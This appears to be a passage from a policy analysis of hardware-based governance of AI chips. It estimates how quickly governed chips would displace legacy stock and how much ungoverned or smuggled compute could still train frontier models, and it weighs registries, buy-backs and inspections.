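CNAS also recommends introducing the features in stages, starting with firmware licences on exported chips and adding stronger physical protection to later generations. Its summary gives a timeline of months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. That range fits the gap between the dates for existing features and those for new hardware. If a regulator waits for the strongest version, it loses several years when a weaker one could have worked.

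*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar path without dates. Companies first adopt security features to protect their models, then governments require the features for some exports, and later an international agreement extends them. Part of this path relied on the US AI Diffusion Framework, whose security rules for some overseas data centers were due to start in 2026. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, which removed one early source of demand for these features.

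Monitoring through firmware could avoid the wait for new chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme in which chips record fingerprints of a model's weights at random times. Inspectors later check a sample of chips, and the developer has to show a training history that would have produced those weights. Chips with suitable security hardware could do this after a firmware update, so the dates for existing features fit this scheme best.

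With ten million H100s in the world, inspectors would need to check only about 6,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. The number of checks rises in proportion to total compute, so the roughly 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 would require about 25,000 a year, or 25 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. But the inspectors would need to know who owns the chips, and the scheme exempts some chips because firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation. Finding all the chips could therefore take longer than updating them.

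RAND, a US research institute, has examined another shortcut. According to Ansari's summary, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations and data traffic, and extra logic could cap both at a licensed maximum. If firmware could provide that logic, the earlier dates would apply. Ansari considers this the weakest of three approaches against a determined owner, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware. He also cites Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. MIRI's rating supports allowing more than the minimum development time, though neither assessment gives a deployment date.

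### Buying ahead of the start date

A long notice period gives buyers time to stockpile legacy chips. Truck buyers did something similar. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that US sales of heavy trucks jumped just before stricter emission standards took effect in 2007, then fell by about as much.

AI chip buyers have tried something similar. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies, worried about new US export controls, had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, only $1 billion of which were for delivery in 2023. In October, before most of the chips were due, the United States extended its controls to the A800, the model they had ordered. However quickly buyers place orders, they can stockpile chips only as fast as factories deliver them.

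If buyers change only when they buy, each month of purchases they bring forward delays the date when governed chips reach half of the stock by about one month. For example, if they bring forward the first three months of purchases after the start date, the legacy stock is as large as it would have been with a start date three months later, so governed chips reach half of the stock about three months later.

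The industry as a whole would struggle to bring forward many months of purchases, because factories are already close to their limits. CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders consistently name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck in expanding compute. One developer could still build a large stockpile by outbidding others, who would then have to wait for governed chips. That would delay the switch for the developer with the stockpile and speed it up for everyone else.

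Stockpiles also quickly become too small for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest language-model training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, although it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, a legacy cluster just large enough for the biggest run on the start date would supply only a fifth to a quarter of the compute needed for the biggest run a year later.

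Regulators could discourage stockpiling by applying the rule when a chip enters service instead of when it is sold, so that buying chips early and storing them would not avoid it. Aarne and Petrie also propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records, followed by random inspections and retrofits where possible. They expect high coverage because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. This is plausible for commercial data centers, but they accept that no census could prove a government had no secret chips. Retrofits would bring some old chips under the same rules as new ones, so the rules could cover most of the stock earlier than the dates above, which count only chips with the feature built in.

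### The Gruenspecht effect

Some owners may keep legacy chips longer because new ones come with restrictions. Car emission rules can cause a similar problem, called the Gruenspecht effect after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). Strict standards for new cars raise their price, so some drivers buy used cars instead. Used cars become more valuable, and owners repair old ones they would otherwise have scrapped. Because the old cars pollute more, the rule reduces emissions less than intended and can even raise them for a time.

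The effect is moderate for cars. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) estimated in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* that a 10% increase in a used vehicle's value reduces the rate at which owners scrap it by about 7%. In their model of US fuel economy standards, the longer life of old vehicles cancelled 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings.

Nobody has measured the same response for AI chips, but the car estimate gives a sense of scale. By that estimate, if legacy chips became 20% more valuable because they had no off-switch, retirements would fall by about 14%, from 10% of old chips a year to 8.6%. In the central case, governed chips would then become a majority of the stock about a week later. If owners stopped retiring legacy chips altogether, the delay would be about two months.

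The effect is so small because the total supply of compute is growing fast. In the central case, chipmakers sell as much compute in the first year after the start date as all the existing chips provide. Scrapping decisions matter much more in the car market, because Americans buy only about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year for a fleet of more than 280 million, or about 6% of the fleet.

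Higher prices for new chips would also have a modest effect. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political support. If buyers spent the same amount in total, a 5% price increase would delay the stock date by about two weeks, and a 20% increase by about two months.

The comparison with cars matters more if growth slows. With growth of 1.3 times a year, the stock date would come about 11 months later if owners stopped retiring chips. Owners would probably also keep more old chips if new ones were scarce.

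Rental prices don't yet show whether customers would pay extra to avoid governance. H100 rents rose during 2026 because computing power was scarce. Nvidia's rule for overseas neoclouds will provide a better test once it takes effect. If H100s, which lack attestation in Fleet Intelligence, then become more expensive to rent from those neoclouds relative to Blackwell chips, some customers may be paying to avoid attestation.

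Frontier training could respond more strongly than these averages imply, because a handful of developers choose the chips for it. A developer that strongly objected to off-switches could keep its largest runs on legacy chips for a year or two, though those runs would be slower or smaller. If OpenAI alone did this, and training were divided in proportion to compute at the end of 2025, up to 28% of frontier training would stay on legacy chips. Governed chips could still do most frontier training, but only if about 70% of the other developers' training had moved to them.

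### Fast and slow forecasts of AI progress

Whether these dates are soon enough depends on how quickly AI advances. Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading company would be running about a million copies of superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. If that is right, only existing features would arrive in time, and only in the early case, while off-switches would come at least a year too late. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's economic and social transformation to take decades, which would leave time for even the late cases. If a dangerous system appeared in the early 2030s, it would arrive at about the same time as off-switches in the central case, and delaying the decision by one or two years could determine which came first. Petrie and colleagues accept that guarantee processors could take too long to be useful if the need is urgent, and that they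 could turn out to be unnecessary.

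## What could the chips without governance features still train?

Even when chips with governance features make up most of the world's compute, the chips without them could still be enough for a frontier training run. If the majority is slim, even the largest run could be done entirely on chips without these features, as long as it needs less than half of the world's compute.

Legacy compute can grow while its share falls. In the central case for off-switches, governed chips become a majority in late 2031. By then, the compute in operation would be about 2.7 times all the compute sold by the start date, so the legacy half would be about 1.4 times that amount. Legacy compute grows in this case because chipmakers keep selling legacy chips during the ramp, and 13% of later sales lack the feature. Even if those sales stopped on the start date, retirements of 10% a year would leave about 80% of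 the old chips two years later.

### A run the size of Grok 4

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it supplies:

**989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP**

A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s, or 0.8% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. In principle, that whole stock could supply about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days.

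If the largest training run's compute keeps growing about fivefold a year from Grok 4, in line with Epoch AI's trend since 2020, it will pass 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from fourfold to sixfold growth. At fourfold, the date would move to the end of 2028, and at sixfold, to the beginning of that year. A tenth of the stock could supply 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest run would pass in early 2027 at fivefold growth.

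A later start date leaves far more legacy compute. In the central case for off-switches, the start date is January 2030. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and doubles every year after that, it will reach 400 million H100e by then. But fivefold growth in the largest run probably can't last until then, because a 90-day run would need 57% of the world's compute. The last column of the table therefore assumes that from 2028 the largest run only doubles each year, in line with the stock.

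| Legacy compute | FLOP in 90 days | Frontier passes it, growing 5× a year | Frontier passes it, growing 2× a year from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 million H100e, end of 2025 | 6 × 10²⁸ | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| A tenth of it | 6 × 10²⁷ | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| All 400 million H100e, January 2030 | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |
| A tenth of it | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

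These dates ignore chip retirements, which would make the mid-2033 date about five months earlier. In the slower case, a frontier run in late 2031 would need only about a fifth of the legacy compute that existed when governed chips became a majority.

The slower case may be the better guide. The 100,000 or so GB200s that OpenAI apparently used for GPT-6 Astra would supply about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, on the assumptions used for Grok 4. That is a quarter of what fivefold growth implies for September 2026. OpenAI may have trained for longer or used faster 8-bit arithmetic, so this doesn't prove a slowdown. Epoch AI also finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them further stops making economic sense.

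### Assembling the chips

Nobody could use the whole stock for one run, because it belongs to many owners and includes designs that would be very hard to combine, such as TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Even a tenth of the 2025 stock is slightly more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year.

The 160,000 H100s needed for a Grok 4-sized run are much easier to find in one place. Epoch AI's data on large sites lists nine data centers with at least that much computing power at the end of 2025 and 15 by late May 2026, including DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia. In China, Alibaba's Zhangbei site had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026, in theory enough to complete a run of that size in under four months.

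A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer. Over nine months, the same run needs about 54,000 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes major AI labs now widely use for training, could halve that number.

A company that can get the chips for the run could afford the electricity, but a site drawing about 225 megawatts would be hard to hide. That figure assumes 160,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each, in a data center that draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 90 days of electricity would cost about $73 million.

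Ageing chips would interrupt the run more often but probably wouldn't prevent it. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, 160,000 H100s would have a GPU-related fault every 30 to 40 minutes. If the rate doubled with age, the developer would need more spares and lose more time to restarts.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes each site smaller and harder to notice, but the sites have to exchange updates to the model. A few large data centers with fast connections can manage this, but it is much harder with smuggled chips that brokers have sold in batches of a few hundred. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever be able to train a near-frontier model across large numbers of home computers, which is one reason they would exempt consumer GPUs from the rules.

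### Better algorithms on old chips

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so a legacy cluster can train better models every year without adding chips. This is the main reason not to be reassured by the dates in the table, which are based on the assumption that legacy chips are harmless once they fall far enough behind the frontier.

Estimates of the rate vary enormously:

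- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3× a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds 4× to 5× when it compares other models with Meta's LLaMA families, but one of its 95% intervals runs from 1× to 10×.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.
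- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16× or 60× depending on how it averages the data, and its author expects about 20× over the next year.

The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need for 90 days to match what Grok 4's training compute achieved in mid-2025.

| Date | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
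| Mid-2026 | 54,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Mid-2027 | 18,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Mid-2028 | 6,000 | 160 | 20 |

Even at 3× a year, the slowest rate in the table, the cluster needed shrinks by more than 95% in three years. The figures in the lower right of the table are hard to believe, because they would mean that a university department could reproduce one of the most expensive models of 2025 by mid-2028.

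A small cluster of legacy chips may not benefit from all of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations help large runs much more than small ones. The total efficiency gain was about 8-fold for models at the level of a 10¹⁵-FLOP Transformer, but about 3,360-fold at far larger scales. If new innovations follow this pattern, a developer limited to a fixed number of old chips will gain less than one whose runs keep growing. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the larger figure is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude.

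Some of the progress also depends on other developers' models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation can't take a developer past the frontier, but it greatly reduces the compute needed to follow it.

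A developer may not need a large training run to get a capable model. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Chips without governance features can run and fine-tune such a model.

### Who holds the legacy chips

Today's ownership data suggests who would hold the old chips. The five largest US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 25% to Google alone and just over 5% to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips.

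| Holder, end of 2025 | Share | H100e | Grok 4-sized runs it could supply at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 million | 31 |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 9.2 million | 57 |
| Chinese companies, legally bought or made in China | Just over 5% | About 1 million | 6 |
| Smuggled to China | 3% | 660,000 | 4 |
| Everyone else | About 21% | About 4 million | 26 |

The last column divides each holding by 160,000 and ignores all practical obstacles, but it still shows why tracking has to be nearly complete. A registry that covered only the hyperscalers would include most of the world's compute but miss enough for more than 30 such runs.

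Location matters as well as ownership, because a government can inspect only sites on its territory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The remaining 18% is in other countries, and much of it may belong to American companies.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show who uses them either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and these aren't counted in China's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses American compute unless it requires cloud companies to verify who rents from them, through something like know-your-customer checks.

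### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts with alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

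The alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and two of them account for about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China.

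The biggest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

The case-based method gives a median of 530,000 H100e, and the market-based method gives 700,000. Their agreement is mild support at best, because both ranges are very wide and both methods use some of the same cases. Earlier estimates aren't independent either, because the market-based method follows a model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e builds on CNAS's figure for 2024.

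Other evidence suggests that the trade is large, but its size remains uncertain. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the sellers' figures unreliable. Epoch AI later found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks, could document only 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, but it considers these counts almost certainly too low.

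Epoch AI's figures provide a check on the total. They imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. With another 660,000 smuggled, China would have had about 9% of the world's 20 million. That is close to the customs-based estimate of 10%, although the customs-based estimate covers a longer period.

Legal sales can add more legacy compute to China than smuggling. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that a US rule from January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips as powerful as the H200, or about a million H100e. Those exports could have added more compute than smugglers had in several years, but Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

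### Registering, buying back and inspecting

Registering legacy chips would be easy for the five companies that own most of them. Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registration low, because listing a chip is a small burden and makes it easier to impose stricter rules later. They would use random inspections to check that the registered owner still had the chips and hadn't connected them to a large undeclared cluster. An international body could also limit the size of legacy clusters and tighten the limit if old chips proved more dangerous than expected. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, considers software location checks feasible on existing GPUs, and these would reduce the number of inspections.

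But a registry is least likely to include the chips that matter most, because someone who smuggled chips to avoid the rules won't register them. Even honest records contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a mistake about Oracle's chips had inflated its category of other owners by about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI found and fixed the mistake, but an error of that size could hide six training runs the size of Grok 4's. A regulator would have better access to sales records than Epoch AI does, though not to smugglers' records.

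A government could also buy legacy chips and destroy them. A used H100 cost $18,500 in March 2026. At that price, 160,000 would cost about $3 billion, and a tenth of the 2025 stock would cost about $37 billion. The purchase would be much cheaper later, because used chips keep losing value. Aarne and Petrie propose retrofits instead.

A voluntary buy-back would mostly attract owners who were never going to break the rules. An owner who wants to train without oversight has a reason to refuse, and the buy-back would make the remaining chips scarcer and more valuable. A compulsory buy-back would avoid this problem, but only for chips the government could find, so it would depend on the registry.

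Inspecting large sites avoids the need to track every chip. A training run of Grok 4's size needs either one site of about 225 megawatts or several smaller ones, and Epoch AI already finds large data centers using satellite images and building permits. But its list covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, and inspectors can't tell from a building's size what its chips are doing. Inspections can also fail. A Chinese broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

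More seriously, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller sites as algorithms improve. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, training a model as capable as Grok 4 was in 2025 would take a cluster of only about 8 megawatts by mid-2028. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or monitor a large amount from the start.

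### Letting the frontier outgrow them

Aarne and Petrie think it is probably enough to govern the moving frontier. They argue that better algorithms also help developers with the most compute, who will therefore stay ahead. These developers can use their stronger models to prepare defences before weaker actors catch up.

How long a legacy cluster would take to match a given frontier model depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the cluster can do one Grok 4-sized run every 90 days, and the compute in the largest governed run grows fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the cluster could match the frontier of mid-2026 about 18 months later, and that of mid-2027 almost three years later. At 10× a year, the delays would be about eight months and 17 months. The delay grows in both cases, but the legacy cluster can still train increasingly capable models.

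That is a problem if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reaches this level is dangerous even if the frontier is far ahead of it, unless the defences are ready. Frontier developers would have to recognise the danger when their own models reached this level, and governments would then have between a few months and a few years to act. If the largest runs grew only twofold a year, the legacy cluster would match the frontier of mid-2026 within eight months at 3× algorithmic progress, and within four months at 10×.
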